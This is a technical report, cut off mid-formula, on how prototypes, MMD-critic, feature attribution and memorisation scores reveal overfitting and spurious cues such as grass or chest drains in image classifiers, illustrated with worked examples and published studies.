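# Detecting Overfitting and Spurious Correlations in Image Classifiers with Prototypes and Feature Attribution

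## What a good test score can hide

An image classifier is a computer program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel", "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable weights, and nobody writes their decision rules by hand. Developers collect images with known labels and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the weights to make the program's output match those labels. They then report how often the program is right on images not used in training.

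An image classifier with a high test score may still have overfit to accidental details of its training images. It may also rely on a spurious correlation, responding to something that merely accompanies the label, such as the meadow behind a cow. Researchers look for these faults with prototypes and feature attribution. A prototype is an image, or part of one, that is typical of a class, either in a dataset or according to a model. Feature attribution scores how much each pixel or region of an input contributed to a prediction.

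### What a test set measures

Developers usually start from a single pool of labelled images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe the standard way to split it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Developers fit the weights on a training set, choose the training settings on a tuning set, and save a test set for the final measurement. Because the split is random, the test images follow the same distribution as the training images. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

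*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theory behind this practice. Images and labels come from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $S$ is the training sample. A classifier $h$ has a true risk $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$, the probability that it mislabels a random new image from $\mathcal{D}$, and an empirical error $L_S(h)$, the share of training images that it mislabels. The generalisation gap is the difference between them, $|L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)|$. The true risk can't be computed because $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, but the error rate on an i.i.d. test set estimates it. If a network is right on 99% of its training images and 70% of its test images, the gap is about 29 points, and the developer has found overfitting, which means that the network has fitted the training data in ways that do not carry over to new data from the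 same source. A perfect training score does not by itself show overfitting because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, modern networks can fit every training image and still do well on new ones.

An i.i.d. test estimates error only under $\mathcal{D}$. If cows in $\mathcal{D}$ nearly always stand on grass, a rule that equates grass with cows has a low error under $\mathcal{D}$, and the test score is correct. Grass is a spurious cue (or shortcut) here, an image feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but has no meaningful connection to the task.

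In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than chance once the positions no longer matched the classes. At least three rules fit the training data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more images of the same kind cannot show which of these rules the network learned.

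### The grass model in numbers

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). They ran photographs through a commercial labelling service, which returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow on an alpine pasture. For two photographs of cows by the sea, the top five labels included water and beach but not cow.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 on grass and 50 elsewhere. A model that mostly detects grass could score almost as well as one that recognises cows about equally well anywhere, because only 50 of the photographs show cows away from grass.

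| Invented figures | On grass (950) | Elsewhere (50) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that mostly detects grass | 931 right (98%) | 10 right (20%) | 941 right (94.1%) |
| Model that recognises cows | 893 right (94%) | 47 right (94%) | 940 right (94.0%) |

The grass detector has the higher overall score. Even a model that failed on all 50 unusual photographs would lose only five points. Comparing training and test accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because training photographs with the same 95-to-5 mix would also give the grass detector about 94%. But in a region where half the cows stand on sand or in barns, its accuracy would drop to 59%, while the other model's would stay at 94%. The 20% in the middle column is the grass detector's worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst.

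A test set that contains only cows also can't reveal the opposite error, where the classifier labels an empty meadow "cow". Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which a network labelled a green hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

### Three faults that come apart

People often use "overfitting" for any failure that appears when a model moves from the laboratory to the field, but three problems should be distinguished: a gap between training and test accuracy, memorisation of single images, and reliance on a spurious cue. A model has memorised a training image if it classifies the image correctly only because the image was in the training set. A model retrained without that image would probably misclassify it.

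A classifier can rely on a cue without memorising training images or becoming less accurate on new ones. In the star-and-moon data, every training image followed the position rule, so the classifier had no exceptions to memorise, and its accuracy on new images of the same kind stayed high.

It is also easy to make a network memorise without a cue. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks still fitted the training set perfectly when random labels replaced the real ones in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. No feature of an image predicts a random label, so the networks could only have memorised the answers.

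Memorisation and the gap are harder to pull apart. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that the two are equal on average: take the mean memorisation over all training images, average it over possible training sets, and the result is the expected generalisation gap. They can still come apart in how the memorisation is spread. If a network memorises 100 mislabelled pictures among 50,000 and nothing else, the gap is about 0.2 points, and no one would notice it. Conversely, a gap of ten points could arise because every training image raises the chance of a correct answer on itself by a tenth. No single image would then count as memorised under the threshold of one half that Feldman suggests. (Both sets of figures are again invented.)

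Memorisation can sometimes help a network classify new images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6 points. Feldman's explanation is that many classes contain rare subtypes with a single example in the training set. A network that stores the one picture of an unusual breed of cow may correctly classify another cow of that breed.

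Memorisation and spurious correlations also do more harm together than separately. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial task in which a cue agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and was easier to learn than the true feature. When the examples had no individual noise, the model learned the cue first, but its errors on the remaining 10% then pushed it towards the true feature. When each example had its own noise, the model used that noise to memorise the exceptions, so training error reached zero and nothing pushed the model off the cue. Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations do harm when combined with memorisation. That seems right for cues with exceptions, but it can't be the full explanation, because a cue without exceptions, as with the stars and moons, never produces the corrective errors.

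There is a similar pattern in Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds, each shown against land or water. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard network's accuracy on land birds on land was 97.3% in training and 97.0% in testing, while its accuracy on land birds on water was 47.8% and 35.7%. The usual sign of overfitting, a drop in accuracy from training to testing, was about twelve points, but it appeared only in a small group whose background contradicted the label. The network did badly on that group even in training, so the background accounts for most of the failure and memorisation for the further drop in testing.

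### Present, used, harmful

Three claims about shortcuts each need their own evidence: that a cue is present in the data, that a model uses it, and that this use harms the model where people rely on the model. Much of the confusion about shortcuts comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

The best-documented case involves chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the image. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for the public CXR14 dataset. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the test images and found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

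The model's AUC, the probability that it gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar split, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. This difference alone does not prove that the model uses the drain, because collapsed lungs without drains may be smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence, since its models gave higher confidence to images with drains whether or not the label was pneumothorax (collapsed lung). If the drain only marked the easy cases, it should not have raised the score of patients labelled healthy. A firmer test would change only the drain in each image, because this one still compares different patients.

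The program does worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which can kill. These are the cases a hospital would want the program to find, since patients with a drain are already under treatment.

Image classifiers often contain information that they don't use to make predictions. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) compares medical models from which a patient's age could be recovered about equally well, to within roughly nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in models trained on biased data. The amount of age information in a model therefore did not show whether the model relied on age.

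Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify which hospital system had produced an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the two training hospitals (34.2% of images) than at the other (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia model itself scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The team then drew training sets with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals. The images still contained signs of the hospital, but these no longer predicted pneumonia, and the model maintained its performance at the outside hospital.

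A model can also use a cue without harm. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, note that people also use context to be more certain of what they see. They call a feature "harmful" only if it can trigger a class by itself, as when a classifier labels a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird" although there is no bird in it. This report uses a wider definition that includes any loss of performance where the model is used, so a grass detector might do no harm if it only ever processes images of pastures.

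### Who decides that a cue is spurious

No calculation on the images can determine whether a cue is spurious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital tag on a radiograph of a hand. They state that it takes domain expertise to judge that the tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. The judgment also depends on the task, since the chest drain is a shortcut for a program that finds collapsed lungs but is what a program that counts treated patients should detect.

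A correlation that isn't causal can still be useful for prediction, so causality alone may not settle whether it is spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of moonlight and tides. Moonlight does not cause tides, but both follow the phase of the moon, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well. In the 65 papers they analysed, very few researchers relied on a causal definition. Most objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a human would use, or did social harm. These criteria can conflict, and a developer has to know the task to choose among them.

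### Two ways of looking

An investigator can examine prototypes, which are images that represent a class. Some are real images selected from the dataset, and a page of typical cow photographs will show at a glance that nearly all of them contain grass. Others are image patches that a classifier learns during training and compares with each new image to reach its decision. A third kind is synthetic, made by starting from a blank image and altering it step by step to maximize the model's response for a class.

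Feature attribution shows which parts of an image drove a single prediction, usually as a heatmap over the image. If the bright region lies on the meadow and not on the cow, there is reason to suspect that the classifier is relying on the meadow.

Images selected from the data alone can show that a cue is present, but not whether a model uses it. Learned prototypes, synthetic prototypes and attribution all depend on the model, so they can provide evidence that it uses the cue, but that evidence is fallible. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution can point to a cue on which the model does not rely. Showing that using the cue does harm requires measuring the model's performance.

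Neuhaus and colleagues isolated one component of a network's response to the class "hummingbird" and generated an image to maximise it. The image showed a bird feeder and no bird. The training photographs with the strongest response on that component also showed feeders, and a feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images. The researchers then collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird".

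## Choosing which training images to look at

Feeders were visible in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, so anyone who looked through a few dozen would have noticed the feeders. But a training set can hold a million images, so an investigator has to decide which few to look at.

The simplest choice is a random sample. If a share $p$ of a class shows some cue, a random sample of $m$ images misses it with probability $(1-p)^m$. Twenty random hummingbird photographs would include no feeders about 4% of the time. If only 5% of cow photographs show cows away from grass, twenty random ones will include none of those 36% of the time, and it takes 59 to bring the risk below 5%. Random sampling takes almost no computation, needs no model, and gives an estimate of the proportions in the class, but near-duplicates take up most of the page. Selection methods are designed to cover more kinds of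 image with fewer pictures.

### Prototypes and criticisms

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic. This method picks prototypes from the real images in a dataset, along with criticisms, which are images that the prototypes represent badly.

The method starts with a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two images are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast it falls.

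MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. MMD-critic looks for a small set $S$ whose distribution is as close as possible to that of all $n$ images, which amounts to maximising

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j).$$

The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many images in the class. The second penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

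Suppose a class has five photographs, three of cows on grass and two of cows on a beach. Each has similarity 1 to itself, 0.9 to others of its kind and 0.1 to the other kind. A grass cow's similarities to all five images add up to 3.0 (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), and a beach cow's to 2.2. One prototype of each kind scores

$$J = \tfrac{2}{10}(3.0+2.2) - \tfrac{1}{4}(1+1+0.1+0.1) = 1.04 - 0.55 = 0.49,$$

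while two grass cows score

$$J = \tfrac{2}{10}(3.0+3.0) - \tfrac{1}{4}(1+1+0.9+0.9) = 1.20 - 0.95 = 0.25.$$

The two grass cows resemble more of the class, but they lose more than they gain by resembling each other.

A large class has too many possible sets to try, so MMD-critic builds one greedily, at each step adding the image that gives the highest $J$. Here it first picks a grass cow ($J = 0.20$, against $-0.12$ for a beach cow) and then a beach cow.

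Greedy search can miss the best set, but it provably reaches at least 63% of the best score if the kernel meets certain conditions. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, lists sufficient conditions, one of which is that the similarity between two different images must not exceed $1/(n^3+2n^2-2n-3)$ if each image has similarity 1 to itself. For five images that limit is 1/162, and for a thousand it is about one in a billion. A Gaussian kernel satisfies this only if $\gamma$ is so large that hardly any two images count as similar, which would defeat the purpose of measuring similarity. So in practice, users rely on greedy search because it tends to work, and it does find the best pair in the cow example.

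### How a rare kind goes missing

In the five-image class, the beach cows are common enough for greedy search to pick one. In a class of 100 photographs with the same similarities, 95 on grass and 5 on a beach, two grass prototypes score 0.77 and one of each kind scores 0.45. The first nine prototypes all show grass, and the tenth pick is a tie between grass and beach. Someone who looked at only six prototypes would see six cows on grass and would not learn that the class also contains cows on a beach.

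Criticisms are meant to fill this gap. MMD-critic finds them with the witness function,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j),$$

which is an image's average similarity to the whole class minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent images like this one, and a negative value means that they over-represent them. The method selects the images with the largest values, ignoring the sign, and adds a term that penalises criticisms for resembling each other.

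With grass prototypes only, each beach cow in the class of 100 has a witness value of 0.141 − 0.100 = 0.041, and each grass cow that is not a prototype has 0.861 − 0.900 = −0.039. Ranked by absolute value, a beach cow is therefore the first criticism, but by only 0.002. An investigator who wants to know what the prototypes leave out would do better to keep the sign, which widens the gap to 0.080. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) does this by taking the points with the largest values of the witness function.

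Whether an image is a criticism also depends on the number of prototypes. With eleven prototypes, a beach cow would be a prototype instead. Most criticisms have nothing to do with spurious cues. When Kim and colleagues ran the method on two dog breeds from ImageNet, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costume. Criticisms are unusual images, and someone still has to check whether the classifier gets them wrong.

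### Similar in which features

Everything so far depends on the similarity scores, which can come from raw pixels, from another network or from the classifier under examination.

In raw pixels, two photographs are similar if they have the same colours in the same places. Kim and colleagues used pixels to compare handwritten digits, which works reasonably well, but for photographs of animals this would mostly group images by background and lighting. For their dog photographs they used features, the numbers that a network computes from an image in one of its layers. A network trained by other researchers turned each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. Such features group images by content much better than pixels do. However, prototypes chosen using pixels or another network's features are the same whichever classifier one wants to examine, so they are evidence only about the data.

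To learn about a classifier, one has to compute the similarities from its own features. Current software such as Xplique, a library for explaining neural networks, makes this easy. Its *MMDCritic* runs the method in whichever layer of the model the user chooses.

Similarity computed from the model's own features may still not reflect what the model learned. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* by ranking the training images by similarity to a test image, first with a trained network and then with one whose weights were random. If the two rankings nearly agree, the score does not reflect anything the network learned. Pixel similarity fails this test because it doesn't use the network. Distance and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of features) passed when computed from the last hidden layer but failed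 when computed from all the layers together. The distance results should also apply to the Gaussian kernel in MMD-critic, because it ranks images in the same order as distance does. MMD-critic users can run a similar check on a classifier by choosing prototypes again with random weights. If the same images are chosen, they reflect the data and not the training.

In slides on MMD-critic, Kim and colleagues suggested evaluating models with kernels that depend on the model, such as the Fisher kernel, which compares how two images would change the model's weights in training. The Fisher kernel passed Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test but did badly on another, which checks whether the training image most similar to a test image belongs to the class that the model predicted. It scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.89 for cosine similarity in the last layer. The cosine of the loss gradients,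 which also compares changes to the weights, scored highest at 0.996. That score probably overstates how well the method works, because the gradients are calculated from the labels as well as the images.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unsupervised Feature Learning with Emergent Data-Driven Prototypicality* that typicality is a property of the dataset, so which images count as typical should not change with the feature space. That requirement is sensible for describing a dataset, but differences between feature spaces are useful for examining a classifier. If cows on grass dominate the prototypes chosen using the classifier's features but not those chosen using another network's, the difference comes from the classifier, or at least from how the two networks were trained.

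Even then, the prototypes show only which images the classifier represents as similar. The classifier may not use everything it represents, as with patients' ages in the medical models.

### Nearest neighbours and class centres

Finding nearest neighbours uses the same similarity scores but takes less computation than choosing prototypes to summarise a class, because it needs only one pass through the training set and no search over sets of images. The investigator takes one image, preferably one that the classifier got wrong, and retrieves the most similar training images. If the classifier labels a camel in a meadow "cow" and the image's nearest neighbours are all cows in meadows, the classifier may be relying on the meadow. This method requires a suspicious image to start from, whereas prototypes can be chosen before anyone has seen an error.

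Another method that takes little compute is to rank images by their distance from the average of their class. The images closest to the average serve as prototypes and the most distant ones as criticisms. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, found that images that contradict a cue, such as cows on a beach, are often not among the distant ones. On ten datasets with known spurious cues, most of them image datasets, they measured how well various scores rank the examples that contradict the cue first. They used average precision, on which a random order scores about the proportion of such examples in the dataset.

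On a dataset of cars in which a second object accompanied the label, ordering images randomly scored 5.0% and ordering them by distance from the class average scored 5.2%. Training the features further on that dataset raised the distance score only to 6.8%. On another dataset, where the cue was the background, random order scored 30.4% and distance scored 35.0%. Distance gave a substantial signal only on very simple data and, to a lesser extent, on Waterbirds.

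Scores based on a trained classifier's behaviour did better. One measured the gap between its predicted probabilities and the correct label, and another measured how uncertain its prediction was. Both clearly beat a random order on all five datasets. A third score counted how often the classifier learned an image during training and then got it wrong again. It reached 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random order, but was not much better than random on some of the other datasets.

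Dharmasiri and colleagues did not test MMD-critic's witness function, which can detect a separate cluster that distance from a single average would miss. But their results suggest that an investigator looking for exceptions to a cue should rank images by how the classifier responds to them.

### Ranking images by how easily the prediction changes

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, selected images in this way. Their method relies on adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person would not notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. At each step, the method computes which direction of change in each pixel would increase the classifier's error, and moves every pixel a small distance $\epsilon$ in that direction:

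$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x), y)\big),$$

where $g$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $\ell$ the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The number of steps needed to change the label is a rough measure of how far the image is from the boundary of its class. Images that keep their label after ten steps become prototypes, and images that lose it after one step become criticisms.

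These prototypes depend on the classifier's decisions as well as its features. Guo and colleagues warn that the selection also varies a great deal with the adversarial attack used and with how one measures the size of a change. Carlini and colleagues treat resistance to attack as only one of five measures of how typical an image is.

A simpler alternative is to take the images that the classifier labels with the most confidence. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) trains a classifier on the raw data, keeps the images of each class that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence, and averages the concepts in them into prototypes. It then scores each concept by how closely its prototype matches the direction that the classifier uses to separate the classes. The high-scoring concepts are candidates for spurious cues.

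Stock and Cisse compared these ways of choosing images in a study with paid online participants. Each participant saw six classes with six images each, and had to assign a new image to the right class. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| How the six images were chosen | Prototypes only | Three prototypes, three criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial steps | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
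| Classifier's confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| At random | 49.8% (no prototypes) | |

Stock and Cisse conclude that the adversarial method represents a class best and that adding criticisms always helps. However, in their own results, criticisms lowered the score for both of the other methods. The evidence for the adversarial method is also weak. They collected 1,600 valid answers over seven conditions, or about 230 per condition, and report a spread of about 3.2 points for each percentage, which is what one would expect from sampling error alone. The best method beat random images by 7.3 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.6 points, so chance could explain it.

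Kim and colleagues had reported a much larger advantage in a four-person pilot study of a similar task, which Jitkrittum reprints. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and 55% with the same number of random images. Stock and Cisse's larger study found almost no difference between MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms (50.6%) and random images (49.8%). Neither study tested whether people noticed a spurious cue, which is a different task from recognising a class. Random images may work about as well as selected ones, so it makes sense to view a random sample alongside the output of any selection method.

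### The basketball photographs

Stock and Cisse then used their method to look for biases in ResNet-101, a widely used ImageNet classifier. They examined the class "basketball" in detail because its photographs often include people. About 53% of the training images showed at least one Black person, and about 55% showed at least one white person. About 78% of the prototypes they inspected showed a Black person and 44% a white person. For the criticisms, the figures were about 20% and 90%.

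A Black person appeared in 78% of the prototypes but only 53% of the training images. If the two figures had matched, the prototypes would simply have reflected the class. The excess must have something to do with how the classifier responds, or with chance, since Stock and Cisse inspected only a subset and do not give its size.

They followed up with pairs of similar photographs from the internet, chosen so that the main visible difference was the skin colour of the people. The classifier labelled every photograph of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels. The pairs are much better evidence than the counts because most of the picture stays roughly constant, though clothing, pose or lighting may still differ. The paper shows a handful of pairs and gives no error rate for a larger set. It also offers an attribution map of one player as support. According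 to the text, the most important regions were the jersey and the player's skin, but the caption mentions the writing on the jersey and then the ball.

Stock and Cisse report two other biases more briefly, without counts or paired tests. The classifier very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", and often labelled street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light".

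Why would a class with nearly equal numbers of Black and white people produce such a bias? Stock and Cisse's guess is that Black people were more common in "basketball" than in the other classes. The measure of bias that Dharmasiri and colleagues use makes this precise. For a class $y$ and a feature $a$, it is

$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a\mid y)}{P(a)},$$

the share of the class that has the feature, divided by the share of the whole dataset that has it. Suppose that 5% of all the images showed a Black person and 25% a white person (both figures are invented). Then $B$ would be 53/5, or about 11, for Black people and 55/25, or 2.2, for white people. The presence of a Black person would be far better evidence for "basketball", even though the class itself looks balanced. Nobody could discover this by looking at the basketball photographs alone.

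### When the prototypes share a background or a tag

If nearly all the prototypes of a class show grass or carry the same hospital tag, and they were selected using pixels or another network's features, it is reasonable to infer that the cue is common in the class. To estimate how common, the investigator has to count the cue in a random sample, because the prototypes are not one. In the class of 100 cows, the first nine prototypes all showed grass, though 5% of the class did not. In the class of five, half the prototypes showed a beach, though only 40% of the photographs did.

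A second random sample, from the other classes, is just as important, because a tag on every X-ray in the dataset will appear on every prototype but does not help a classifier tell labels apart.

A cue that is common in one class and rare in the others may still have no effect on the classifier's predictions. If the cue is more frequent among prototypes selected by adversarial steps or by confidence than in the class as a whole, that is stronger evidence that the classifier uses it. But a cue can also be more frequent among the prototypes because it accompanies something else. For example, photographers may stand closer to cows in a meadow than to cows on a beach, which makes the cows on grass larger and easier to recognise. The prototypes would then show grass more often even if the classifier used only the cow. To find out whether the classifier uses the grass, someone has to change the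 grass and leave the cow unchanged.

A classifier may still rely on a spurious cue even if its prototypes are varied. The feature space used to choose the prototypes may not capture a small tag, and then the tag has no effect on which images are chosen. People may also be unable to see the cue when they look at the prototypes. This may be true of the signs that show which hospital an X-ray came from.

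## Testing whether a model has memorised training images

A network is most likely to memorise the unusual images that turn up as criticisms. To find out whether it has memorised a particular image, a developer can retrain it without that image and check whether it still labels the image correctly.

### The memorisation score

Feldman turns this test into a number. Let $p_{\text{with}}(x)$ be the probability that a network trained on the whole training set gives image $x$ the label it has there, and let $p_{\text{without}}(x)$ be the same probability for a network trained on everything except $x$. The memorisation score is the difference:

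$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = p_{\text{with}}(x) - p_{\text{without}}(x).$$

These are probabilities because training starts from random weights, so the same data can produce different networks.

Suppose a training set contains one photograph of a cow on a beach. Of 100 networks trained on the full set, 95 label it "cow". Of 100 networks trained on everything else, 20 do. The photograph's score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so most of the correct answers depend on the photograph having been in the training set. A cow on grass might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01. (All these figures are invented.)

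Measuring the score this way takes far too much computation. Getting the error down to about 0.1 requires on the order of 100 training runs per image, or about five million runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang avoid this by using each network to estimate the scores of all the images. They train many networks, each on a new random 70% of the training set. For any image, about 70% of the networks have trained on it and 30% have not, and the estimated score is the difference in accuracy on that image between the two groups.

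They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet. The beach cow's score would have a standard error of about 0.01 with 4,000 networks and about 0.08 with 100, which is still small enough to tell 0.75 from 0.

The estimate is for networks trained on 70% of the data, so it could differ from the score for the full set. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) checked this by computing the original score for 150 random CIFAR-100 images and found that the estimates followed it closely.

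Feldman and Zhang also tried training the whole network once on all the data, then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images in CIFAR-100 with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, and they gave the memorised images features close to those of other images in the same class. A developer who keeps the earlier layers fixed could therefore wrongly conclude that the network has memorised almost nothing.

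Networks fit nearly all their training images, so the first probability in the formula is usually close to 1, and the score is roughly one minus the accuracy of networks that never trained on the image. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score therefore measures whether a network can generalise to the image, not memorisation itself. The paper instead measures how accurately a network can learn random labels for the images, and this measure did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's scores. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how much detail a network stores, since it may store details of a typical cow that it would have recognised anyway. But the score does measure which correct answers depend on having trained on the image, which is what someone looking for overfitting wants to know.

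Duplicates are a more practical problem. If the training set contains two copies of the beach photograph, removing one has almost no effect, and each copy scores close to 0. Training on random subsets only partly solves this. A network that did not train on one copy has still trained on the other about 70% of the time, so it classifies the photograph correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.725. The estimated score is 0.95 − 0.725 = 0.225, although networks memorise the photograph as much as they did without the duplicate.

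### Memorised images that help

Feldman and Zhang looked at the images and found that those with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Of the images with scores near 1, only the atypical ones, such as the unusual breed of cow, could help the model classify new images.

To test this, they applied the same subtraction to test images. The influence of a training image on a test image is the accuracy on the test image of networks trained with the training image, minus the accuracy of networks trained without it. They searched for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, covering 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had that much influence.

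CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs of a memorised training image and a similar test image. When Feldman and Zhang retrained networks without the training images in these pairs, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Memorising the training images had helped the networks to classify similar test images.

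However, part of this benefit is an artefact. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. A network that has memorised one image in such a pair will classify the other correctly, which raises the test score but doesn't help it classify photographs from other sources. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs, so much of the benefit is probably real. A high memorisation score is therefore a reason to inspect an image, but isn't enough to justify deleting it.

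### Five scores for how typical an image is

*Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) compared five ways to score how well a dataset represents an image.

| Score | What it measures | Result for a typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distance | The smallest change to the pixels that changes the predicted label | Large |
| Holdout retraining | How much the prediction changes after further training on other images | Small |
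| Ensemble agreement | How closely networks of different sizes agree | Close |
| Confidence | The highest probability that a network gives to any class, averaged over networks | High |
| Private training | The strictest privacy setting at which networks reliably get the label right | Strict |

Differentially private training limits how much any one image can change the weights and adds random noise. Stricter privacy settings make it harder for a network to memorise an image, so the network can label that image correctly only if enough other images support that label.

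The five scores correlated strongly with one another on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). They also roughly matched human judgment. Carlini and colleagues showed 400 online workers grids of nine random images from one class and asked each worker to pick either the best or the worst example. For MNIST, 25% of the "worst" choices were in the bottom tenth by adversarial distance, compared with 10% by chance. When 50 workers saw the same grids, they showed 80% agreement on the worst image and 27% on the best, compared with 11% by chance.

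Carlini and colleagues were most interested in the images on which the scores disagree. They looked for images that rank in the top quarter on agreement and confidence, but in the bottom half on private training, adversarial distance and holdout retraining. The last two scores measure closeness to a class boundary. Networks are confident about such an image, but a small change to the pixels or the weights can change the label they give it, and networks that cannot memorise single images tend to get it wrong. Carlini and colleagues infer that the confidence comes from memorisation, and call these images "memorized exceptions".

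In the "shirt" class of Fashion-MNIST, the exceptions included a shirt that looked like a dress and others that looked like shorts. Many looked like T-shirts or pullovers, which are separate classes.

Images that do badly under private training but well on the other scores are rare but valid examples. In MNIST, they included every handwritten 1 with serifs. A developer might want to collect more images like these, whereas the odd shirts may need new labels.

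The term "memorized exception" slightly overstates the evidence, because the human study tested whether images were typical, not whether networks had memorised them. Confidence and agreement also ignore the label, so networks could be confident that an image labelled "shirt" shows a dress. Carlini and colleagues tried leaving single images out of training on MNIST, but found no significant effect on individual test images. Feldman and Zhang later used thousands of networks and found 35 influential pairs in MNIST, which suggests that the earlier experiment was too small to detect them. An investigator can use the five scores to choose which images to examine, but confirming memorisation still requires retraining.

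### Estimates from a single training run

Several recent methods try to estimate the memorisation score without training thousands of networks. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, use the cumulative sample loss, which is an image's loss added up over the whole of training:

$$\operatorname{CSL}(x_i) = \sum_{t} \ell(w_t, x_i),$$

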